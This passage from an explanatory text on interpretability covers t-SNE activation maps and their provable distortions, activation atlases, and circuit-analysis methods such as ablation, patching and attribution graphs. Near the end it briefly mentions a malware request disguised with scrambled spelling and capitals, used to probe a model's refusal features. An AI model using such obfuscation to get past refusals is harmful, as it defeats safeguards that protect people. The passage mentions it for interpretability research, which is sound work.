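qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖mₖ − mₗ‖²)⁻¹

with the sum over all pairs of different points. This formula comes from the t-distribution, which has a much heavier tail than the Gaussian. At a distance of 5, a Gaussian weight with a width of 1 is about 0.000004, while 1/(1 + 25) is 0.038. The heavy tail is there because a plane has far less room than a high-dimensional space, and points at moderate distances would otherwise crowd together in the middle. With the t-distribution, two points must be much further apart on the map to reach a given low similarity, which opens up gaps between groups.

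Finally, the program arranges the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities:

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE starts from an initial layout and moves all the points in small steps that lower the divergence. Early on, it exaggerates the attraction between neighbours so that groups can form. A term in the sum is large when two neighbours in the layer (large p) are far apart on the map (small q). A pair with a very small p adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the two points are close together on the map. The method is therefore much better at keeping neighbours together than at keeping distant points apart. The divergence also has many local minima, so two runs on the same activations can produce different maps.

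### Mapping a network that plays Atari games

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) used t-SNE to study deep Q-networks that had learned to play the Atari games Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. A deep Q-network takes recent screen frames and estimates the future reward from each possible action. The researchers recorded 120,000 game states and, for each one, the activations of the 512 units in the last hidden layer. They used PCA to reduce the 512 activations to 50 principal components, then ran a fast approximation of t-SNE.

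The result was a scatter of unlabelled points, some in visible groups. Zahavy and colleagues built a viewer to find out what the groups had in common. It coloured the points by the network's value estimate, by time, or by properties such as the ball's position, which they extracted from the screen with handwritten code. Clicking on a point showed its frame and saliency map, and arrows showed which state followed which.

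In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side and send the ball above the wall. Three groups on the map contained states in which the agent was digging on the left. The groups differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered these groups, it stayed in them until it finished the tunnel. The researchers concluded that the network treats tunnel digging as a separate stage of play. The map suggested the groups, but the researchers needed the colouring and the frames to interpret them, and the record of play to order the stages.

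Another group contained states in which a bug in the game emulator had let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did when the tunnel was complete. This is a good reason to make such maps, since nobody would have thought to search for that group.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers before the oxygen runs out. The network scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. Colouring the map showed that its groups differed by oxygen level and by whether the agent had picked up a diver. But the explanation for the poor score came mainly from other evidence. Saliency maps suggested that the network sometimes overlooked a diver and sometimes mistook a diver for an enemy, so the agent shot at it. The handwritten features showed that the agent never visited the bottom of the screen and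 never collected more than two divers.

Saliency maps also showed that the digits of the score influenced the network's value estimates. The second screen of Breakout differs from the first only in the score, and the best networks of the time reached around 450 of the 896 available points, about one screen's worth. Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network had come to depend on the digits, which would make the second screen unfamiliar to it. They suggested training a network with the digits hidden.

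The researchers did test one product of the map on games kept out of the analysis. A clustering program grouped the states by their map coordinates and value estimates. From 100 games, the researchers estimated how play moves between the groups, separately for the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring games. They then followed 60 other games and flagged a game as soon as its moves between groups looked more like those of the low-scoring games. The unflagged games scored above the average of all 60, by 36% in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The groups therefore carried some information about new games. However, the same agent played these games under the same conditions, and the method predicted poor scores, not particular actions. The method also used the value estimates, so the result can't be attributed to the map alone.

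### Activation atlases

An activation atlas is a related map that shows images instead of points. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* explains how researchers build one. They collect a layer's activations on a million images and lay them out on a plane with UMAP, a newer method that also tries to keep neighbours together. They then divide the plane into a grid, average the activations in each cell, and use the feature visualisation described earlier to synthesise an image that represents each average. The paper of the same title (2019) also labels each cell with the class that its average activation most supports, based on a linear approximation of its effect on the network's class scores. These labels give the atlas some information about outputs, which an ordinary t-SNE map lacks.

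OpenAI, which developed the technique with Google, describes an atlas made to show how an image classifier tells woks from frying pans. Much of it was as expected, with rounder and deeper shapes for woks, but noodles also seemed to count in favour of "wok". The researchers tested this by adding noodles to the corner of an image, which fooled the model 45% of the time. Some other attacks people designed this way succeeded up to 93% of the time.

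This prediction, made by looking at the atlas, was about altered images that the network had not seen. It was wrong for most of them, because the atlas showed which way noodles push the decision but not whether they push it far enough to change it. An atlas also has the weaknesses that Geirhos and colleagues found in synthesised images, and it covers only activations that the sampled images produce.

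### Cluster size and distance between clusters

The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map doesn't reliably show how spread out its points are in the original data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested two common readings of these maps, that large clusters are spread out and that distant clusters are very different, on artificial data whose structure they knew. When they made one cluster ten times as spread out as another, the two came out about the same size on the map. This happens because t-SNE adjusts the width σᵢ for each point. If all the distances within an isolated cluster double, the program doubles σᵢ for its points and gets the same probabilities as before.

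In another test, they generated three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this arrangement well, but at lower perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried reproduced it well. An analyst with real activations doesn't know the right arrangement in advance, so they can't tell which perplexity to trust.

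Some clusters in a t-SNE map do not exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions and, at a perplexity of 2, got what looked like dramatic clumps. At a perplexity of 30, the clumps were gone and the points were spread evenly, which is a fair picture of high-dimensional noise. Comparing maps at several settings is therefore an easy precaution.

Many researchers don't take such precautions. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used dimensionality reduction (methods like t-SNE, UMAP and PCA) to analyse data visually. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them, and more than 40% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. The reviewers concluded from earlier evaluations that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging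 distances, densities or how well classes are separated. They found that researchers often used the two methods for the unsuitable tasks anyway.

Judging class separation matters most for interpretability, because researchers often use it to explain how a trained classifier tells classes apart. t-SNE tends to exaggerate the gaps between classes, so a classifier can appear to separate them more clearly than it does. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at. A reader who sees only the published map can't tell how many others the researchers rejected.

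The review is limited to visual analytics and doesn't focus on papers about neural networks. Its verdicts depend mostly on the choice of method and don't account for settings, which nearly all the studies left out. Around half the papers that used PCA or another older method also misused it.

### What a map can prove about clusters and outliers

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) showed that some of these problems are inherent in the method and that no choice of perplexity removes them. Its central observation is that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the earlier example, a point had neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, with probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the weights exp(−50.5) and exp(−52). Both weights have shrunk by the same factor, exp(−50), which cancels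 when t-SNE divides by their sum, so the probabilities are still 0.82 and 0.18. The perplexity is also unchanged, so the program picks the same σᵢ.

But the geometry has changed a great deal. The distances were 1 and 2, so one neighbour was twice as far away as the other. Now they are √101 and √104, or about 10.05 and 10.20, so one is only 1.5% farther away than the other.

A common measure of how strongly data is clustered is the silhouette score. For a single point it is

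s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. A score of 1 means perfect clusters, and 0 means no separation. If the neighbour at distance 1 belongs to the point's own cluster and the one at distance 2 to another, the score is 0.5. After the constant is added, it is about 0.015.

Bergam and colleagues proved that even a t-SNE map with perfect clusters may come from data with almost no separation. For any dataset with a clustering whose average silhouette score is S, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a score of ε·S for which t-SNE has exactly the same possible outputs at every perplexity. The possible outputs are the layouts at which the divergence has zero slope, where the program could stop. The researchers also built a less separated counterpart to a real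 dataset of 2,638 cells, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

The clusters on such a map partly reflect real structure, since adding a constant preserves the order of the distances. Each point in the impostor has the same nearest neighbours as in the original, but they are closer than other points by a much smaller margin. Ignoring the constant can be useful, because independent noise in a very large number of dimensions also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. The result isn't exact if the analyst first applies PCA, as Zahavy and colleagues did, but Bergam and colleagues found that datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar maps after that step.

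A second theorem shows that t-SNE can be unstable. Any two maps it can produce for n points, however different, can come from two datasets whose squared distances between points differ by an arbitrarily small amount. In these datasets, all the points are nearly the same distance from one another, which is common in high-dimensional data. In a demonstration with 200 points, changes of no more than 1% produced strikingly different maps.

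Adding a single point to a dataset can make the clusters in its t-SNE map disappear. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them correctly. They then added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, most points are closer to the average than to each other, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the map no longer showed two clusters. They tried a similar attack on representations of 2,225 BBC news articles from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 carefully chosen points roughly halved the map's silhouette score.

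The map has the opposite effect on outliers, making them look less extreme than they are. The researchers measured how extreme an outlier is by the width of the empty gap between it and all the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1 if that diameter is less than 1). They proved that on a t-SNE map with many points this number can't exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. This is because each point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1. Even a point far from all the others has that total spread over them, which pulls it towards them on the map. In practice the number seldom rose above 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart.

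Jeon and colleagues nevertheless consider t-SNE suitable for finding outliers, citing a user study in which people did this better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both findings can be right, since a map may show an outlier outside a cluster without preserving its true distance from it. But the fraud example shows that outliers can also appear among ordinary points, so a map without visible outliers is poor evidence that every input was normal.

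As Bergam and colleagues recount, Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE will show the clusters in a dataset if they are sufficiently well separated and roughly round. These proofs are compatible with the newer theorems because they don't imply the converse, so a map can still show clusters when the data has no strong ones. A map without clusters doesn't rule them out in the data either. Yang and colleagues (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, and these datasets didn't meet the conditions of the proofs.

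The negative theorems establish that misleading datasets exist, but not that trained networks often produce them. An analyst can check whether a particular set of activations is misleading by calculating the silhouette score from the original activations, which takes little effort and doesn't depend on the map.

### Placing a new input on the map

Standard t-SNE finds the positions m₁, …, mₙ jointly and outputs coordinates for those n inputs only. To add another input, the analyst has to run the program again with n + 1 points, which may move all the others. PCA, by contrast, produces a formula that turns any activation into coordinates, including activations that were not in the original collection.

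Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, offer a way round this, the leave-one-out map. It adds the new activation a to the collection, keeps the old positions fixed, and looks for the best position for the new point alone:

f(a) = the m that minimises KL(m₁, …, mₙ, m)

This approximates a full run well only if adding one point barely moves the others. Liu and colleagues checked this on simulated and real data, and the old points typically shifted by 3–7% of the layout's overall size. However, they started each second run from the first layout, which favours small shifts. There are also exceptions, such as the point that Bergam and colleagues placed at the average.

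The leave-one-out map also shows where t-SNE's positions are unreliable. Liu and colleagues generated two overlapping clusters and moved a new point in a straight line from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Between 47% and 48% of the way, its position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other. The divergence had two separate low points, one at each cluster, and a tiny change in the input was enough to change which was lower. An input halfway between two clusters can therefore appear to belong firmly to one of them.

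A t-SNE map can place unfamiliar inputs inside the clusters of familiar categories. Liu and colleagues took ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ten categories of animals and vehicles, and mapped its activations on test images together with those on photographs of textures, which belong to none of the categories. Some of the textures landed inside the compact clusters for deer, trucks and cars. In the original activations, these textures resembled both the familiar categories and the other textures, but the map did not show this ambiguity, so anyone without the labels would have taken them for ordinary deer and trucks.

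To detect such cases, the researchers calculate a perturbation score, which measures how far a point moves on the map when its activation changes by a moderate amount. A high score means the point is near one of the jumps. For the three clusters they examined, the score separated misplaced textures from genuine members with an average AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen misplaced image scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is useful as a warning, but it would miss many of the misplaced images.

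Parametric t-SNE replaces the missing formula with a second neural network, trained to turn activations into map coordinates using the same divergence as t-SNE for its loss. This network can place any new activation immediately, but it has learned only from the original collection, so its coordinates for an activation unlike any in that collection are extrapolated and may be wrong. A simpler method places the new point in the middle of its nearest neighbours from the original collection, which assumes that some of them are close to it.

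Even if the position is right, it doesn't show what the output will be. t-SNE uses only the distances between activations, not the weights that later layers apply to them. In the toy network, raising h1 by 0.1 moves the activation as far as raising h3 by 0.1, so t-SNE treats the two changes alike, but the first adds 0.2 to y and the second subtracts 1.

The input (0.6, 0.6) is well within the toy network's normal range and produces the activations (0.2, 0, 0). In activation space, its nearest neighbours among the four inputs in the table are (0, 0) and (0, 1), both at a distance of 0.2. The input (1, 1) is four times as far away. An accurate map would therefore place the new point beside two inputs that the network classifies as "no". But y is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is above 0, so the network classifies the new input as "yes".

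## How do researchers infer how active units combine into an output?

A unit's effect on the output depends on its activation and on what later layers do with that activation. Descriptions of units and maps of layers mostly leave out this later processing, so researchers can instead calculate a unit's contribution from the weights, or change the unit and measure how the output changes. With enough of these results, they try to identify a *circuit*, a subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour.

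### Units that fire together

Co-activation, meaning which units fire on the same inputs, is the easiest thing to record, but units that fire together can have opposite effects on the output. On the input (1, 0.5), the toy network's h1 and h2 both have an activation of 0.5. Both fire because x1 is high, but h1 adds 1 to the output and h2 subtracts 0.5. An analyst who had only the activations could not tell that the two units oppose each other.

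Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) made a similar point about image classifiers in *SUMMIT*. Their tool first lists the channels of Inception-V1 that fire most strongly for each class of image. Because this list doesn't show how the channels combine, the tool also estimates how much each channel influences those in the next layer. For the tench, a yellow-brown fish, it found a channel for hands holding fish, which received input from channels for scales, people and fish. A list of active channels would have included the one for people but not shown this connection. The network probably learned it from photographs of anglers with their catch.

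### Direct contributions

In an ordinary layer, the influence of one unit on another is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. Analysts call this a direct contribution. In the toy network, the contributions of the three units add up to the output exactly:

| Input | From h1 (2·h1) | From h2 (−h2) | From h3 (−10·h3) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
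| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | no |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |

At (1, 1), h1 contributes all of the output, and removing it changes the answer from "yes" to "no". At (1, 0), h2 contributes all of the output, but removing it only raises y from −1 to 0, so the answer is still "no". A unit can therefore contribute all of the output even when removing it doesn't change the answer.

A direct contribution includes only a unit's one-step effect on the output. In a deep network, the unit also affects the output indirectly, by changing units in the layers between. Those units apply nonlinear functions such as the ReLU, so the analyst can't calculate the indirect effect just by multiplying the weights along the way.

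### Gradients and integrated gradients

For networks with many layers, researchers usually calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input feature or unit changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every unit. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding input or activation gives a simple attribution score.

Such scores can be badly wrong when the output doesn't change at a steady rate. At (0.5, 1), the toy network's output is 1, and it rises twice as fast as either input. Multiplying this gradient of 2 by the inputs gives scores of 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, which add up to three times the actual output. The gradient is correct near (0.5, 1), but h1 doesn't fire until the inputs add up to more than 1, so the output doesn't rise for most of the way from (0, 0).

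Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, correct this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x. If F is the output, the score of input feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take (0, 0) as the baseline. On the way to (0.5, 1), the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the line and 2 for the last third, so its average is 2/3. The scores are 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 for x1 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 for x2. They now add up to 1, the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

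The scores depend on the baseline. If the line starts at (1, 0) instead, x1 scores −2/3 and x2 scores 8/3. These scores also add up to the difference between the outputs, which is 2, but now x1 counts against "yes". An attribution score therefore explains why the output differs from the output at the baseline, and its meaning is unclear unless the analyst names the baseline.

### Ablation and activation patching

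Ablation tests a unit by removing its influence and running the rest of the network as usual. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the activation to 0, but later units may rely on a typical activation that is not 0. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in a language model, and instead replaced activations with their average over a set of reference inputs. This mean ablation removes the information that varies between those inputs and keeps what they have in common.

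The choice between zero and mean ablation can change the conclusion. Zero ablation of h1 at (1, 1) changes the answer to "no", as before. Mean ablation replaces h1 with 0.25, its average over the toy network's original four inputs. This lowers y only to 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the answer is still "yes". Both results are valid, because zero ablation tests what happens without any signal from h1, while mean ablation tests what happens when h1 no longer depends on the input.

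Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input. At (0, 1), h1 is 0 and the answer is "no". Inserting this 0 into the run on (1, 1) changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Inserting the 1 from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) raises y from 0 to 2 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes". So h1 accounts for the whole difference in output between these two inputs. The result might differ for another pair of inputs.

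Patching can also produce combinations of activations that never normally occur. Suppose that both inputs to the toy network always lie between 0 and 1, and that an analyst takes h2 = 1 from the run on (1, 0) and inserts it into the run on (1, 1). Now h1 and h2 are both 1. No permitted input can produce this, because h1 reaches 1 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0. Suppose also that a later layer has a unit k = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1.5). On permitted inputs h1 + h2 never exceeds 1, so k is always 0, but the patch raises it to 0.5. The analyst would then attribute to h2 an effect that it never has on permitted inputs. Using closely matched pairs doesn't rule this out, since these two inputs differ in only one feature. Arora and colleagues warn that zero ablation can also produce activations unlike any the model normally has.

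### The car detector

The modern study of circuits began with image classifiers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that once researchers know what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, they can read simple algorithms from the weights between them. The image classifier Inception-V1 suits this approach because the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. A positive weight in the top row means that the later unit fires more strongly if the earlier one detects something near the top.

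One unit in the middle of the network detects cars. Its weights are positive for window detectors near the top of its field of view and for wheel detectors near the bottom, so it responds to the arrangement of the parts as well as the parts themselves. These weights imply that an upside-down car should activate the unit less. An analyst could not have learned this from the unit's top images if every car in them was upright.

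In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than giving it a unit of its own. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was saving units through superposition, since cars and dogs seldom appear together. If Cammarata's more recent reading of the unit for cats and cars also applies here, these units may detect a shape that cars and dogs share.

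Reading the weights gives a hypothesis about how a circuit works. Olah and colleagues proposed testing it by editing the weights, since researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict the effect. *Curve Circuits* (2021) went further with curve-detecting units in the same network. The researchers built an artificial network from scratch, using only the main ideas of the circuit they had found. Its units responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the learned ones. This is good evidence that the researchers had understood the main algorithm, though the original circuit also had many small weights whose role they did not know.

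### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues applied circuit analysis to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives each possible next token a score called a *logit*, and the researchers subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them. Later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reported an accuracy of only 79.7% on this task, probably because the model can also be wrong by scoring a word other than the two names highest.

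The researchers worked backwards from the output, using a refined form of patching called path patching. For each sentence, they made a counterpart with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They ran the model on the original sentence but replaced one head's activation with its activation from the counterpart, only along the direct path from that head to the output. If the logit difference dropped sharply, the output depended directly on that head. They then looked for the heads that influenced this first group, and so on back towards the input.

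They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. In the example, the main steps are:

1. *Duplicate token heads* act at the second "John". They draw information from the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. *Previous token heads* and *induction heads* do the same job together by another route.
2. *S-inhibition heads* act at the end of the sentence. They pick up this signal and steer the next group away from "John".
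3. *Name mover heads* then draw information mostly from "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Negative name mover heads are attention heads that lower the score of the correct name, which might help the model avoid overconfidence. Backup name mover heads take over if the regular name mover heads fail.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that the positions a head draws on can be misleading evidence of its function. Wang and colleagues also tested what the name movers write, by calculating what each one would output if it drew only on a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

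To test the whole circuit, they applied mean ablation to every head outside it. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit retained 87% of the original performance. However, they left the MLP layers intact throughout. Removing every MLP layer except the first made the model unable to do the task, so the 26 heads do not fully explain how it finds the name.

### When other parts compensate

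Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads. They ablated all the known ones at once, and to their surprise the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

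Because other parts of a network can compensate, a small effect after ablation doesn't prove that a part was unimportant. Suppose the toy network had a backup unit b = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1 − h1), which also adds twice its activation to the output. As long as h1 works normally, b is zero on every input. If an analyst sets h1 to zero at (1, 1), b rises to 1 and y is still 2. The analyst might conclude that h1 had nothing to do with the answer, although h1 produced all of it in the intact network.

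Backup parts also make it hard to know when a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compared their performance. The two performed alike when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when a search program chose heads to make the performance gap as large as possible, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit still lacked something that the full model could use.

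The researchers also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the more complete circuit's. A circuit can therefore reproduce the output very well while leaving out parts that researchers know the model has.

### Scoring a circuit

Researchers now usually test a circuit in two ways. They check whether it is sufficient by keeping the circuit and ablating everything else, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit and keeping everything else. Let m be a measure of the output such as the logit difference. In the version that Arora and colleagues use, the scores for a circuit C are

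faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m(M) is the result for the full model, m(∅) the result with every unit under study ablated, m(C) the result with only the circuit intact, and m(rest) the result with only the other units intact. The researchers average each difference over many inputs before dividing. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because the other units alone should give the same result as ablating every unit under study. This faithfulness score is narrower than faithfulness in the general sense because it covers only how well the circuit reproduces the chosen measure.

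The same circuit can get different scores under zero ablation and mean ablation. If the circuit is h1 alone and the measure is y at (1, 1), zero ablation gives m(M) = 2, m(∅) = 0, m(C) = 2 and m(rest) = 0. Both scores are then perfect, with faithfulness at 1 and completeness at 0. Mean ablation over the original four inputs gives m(∅) = 0.25, m(C) = 1.75 and m(rest) = 0.5, so faithfulness is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86, and completeness is 0.25/1.75, or about 0.14. Under both methods, leaving out h3 does not affect either score, because h3 is zero on all four inputs.

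### Attribution graphs

Finding the indirect-object circuit took much manual work and explained only one narrow task. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for tracing the steps behind a model's response to almost any prompt. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of learned features that fire rarely and together imitate the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

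Substituting these features for the MLP units gives a *replacement model*. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded easy cases by including only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Agreement of 50% is too low for studying a particular response, so the researchers build a local version for each prompt. They keep the original model's attention patterns fixed and add error terms that make up the difference between the features' output and the real MLP output. The local version then reproduces the original output exactly, but the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the local version has the right mechanism.

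The next step is to draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all the direct paths between them. This is the same activation-times-weight calculation as in the toy network. A full graph can have millions of connections, so a program removes those with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group features with similar roles by hand.

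*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed two routes to this answer. In the first, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin", as expected if the model worked out the state and then recalled its capital. The second ran more directly from Dallas to "Austin", as expected if the model had memorised a link between the two cities.

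The researchers tested the two-step route in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, this is strong evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

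Such interventions don't always give the expected result. In the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, and the model's output changed from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By that logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the output was 91. Researchers also often push features to the negative of their normal activation or beyond, which may put the model into states it would never otherwise reach. Part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic because the technique holds some layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

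### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these explain only a small part of what the model does.

One major limitation is that the method keeps attention patterns fixed, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model wrote "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the name because "Aunt" came right before it. Newer tools have begun to address this. Neuronpedia now offers graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B that show which features cause attention to move from one position to another.

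Error terms are another problem, because a graph can't show where they come from. When Ameisen and colleagues tested a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph showed that features related to refusal were active, but not what had activated them. Explanations are most valuable for unusual prompts like this one, but the graph was least useful here, probably because the transcoder had seen little similar text in training.

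Graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This matters when a response depends on a feature being suppressed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the question is about a well-known person. To explain why the model invents an answer, an analyst needs to know why these features were inactive, but a graph of active features doesn't include them.

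To try to avoid these problems, researchers can study the weights between features directly, since they are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that many large weights connect features that never fire together on ordinary text. To filter these out, they multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together, and the remaining connections made more sense. But the results then depend on co-activation again. A connection through which one feature reliably suppresses another will look unimportant because the two seldom fire together, and a connection that matters only on unusual inputs will disappear.

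Finally, the replacement model may compute its results differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged quickly in later layers. The graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but an explanation that involves a long chain of steps needs testing in the original model.

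### Circuits of single units

Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the MLP units themselves, without using the replacement model. They first studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", which take "are" and "is". For each type of sentence, they scored the units on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring units, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 held-out pairs.

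The scoring method made a large difference. Integrated gradients need several passes through the model and can be noisy in deep networks. The researchers instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass and replaces each non-linear step with a linear approximation that is exact for the current input. With RelP, about 200 units were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The held-out sentences followed the same templates as the others, so this result applies only to familiar inputs.

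The researchers also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found small groups of units that represented intermediate steps, such as the state a city is in, and they could change the model's answer by altering these units. So the two-step route is not just a product of Anthropic's transcoder.

Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, had found that transcoder features were easier to interpret than single units and gave better graphs. The two studies used different models and measures, and Arora and colleagues compared units mainly with sparse autoencoders. Their results show that a small number of units can control a behaviour, but this doesn't guarantee that a person can understand what each unit does.

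### Circuits for a single query

Circuits such as the one for indirect objects describe a skill that the model uses on many inputs. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the connections behind the answer to one question, again without a replacement model. They found that the usual faithfulness score can be misleading for single questions. It divides by the difference between the model's performance on the original question and on a version with the key information removed, and this difference can be tiny. In one case the model scored −0.04 on the original question and −0.16 on the altered one, while the circuit scored 0.10. This gives the circuit a faithfulness of more than 2, although it is far from matching the model.

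Their replacement penalises any departure from the model's own performance, in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|L(M, q) − L(C, q)| / |L(M, q) − L(M, q′)|, 1)

L is the performance measure, M the model, C the circuit, q the question and q′ the altered version. NDF is 1 if the circuit performs exactly like the model. It is 0 if the circuit's performance differs from the model's by at least as much as altering the question changes the model's performance, as in the example.

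Most methods for choosing connections score each one separately, but the effects of separate changes don't necessarily add up to the effect of making them together. For example, when the toy network's inputs are (1, 1), setting x1 to 0 lowers y by 2, and setting x2 to 0 lowers it by 3, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 2, not 5. Connections with high individual scores may therefore work poorly as a group.

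Wu and Barez get round this by generating nine paraphrases of the question. They build one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, then keep whichever best reproduces the model's performance on the original. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average NDF of about 0.6. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed about half of the connections to reach the same level.

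Picking the best of ten circuits makes it more likely that the chosen circuit reproduces the answer by luck, and several different circuits may reproduce it equally well. Wu and Barez checked for this in GPT-2 small by comparing circuits of 500 connections built from one indirect-object sentence, its paraphrases and the task as a whole. All of the circuits shared 66 connections, which suggests a common core, but most of each circuit was outside it.

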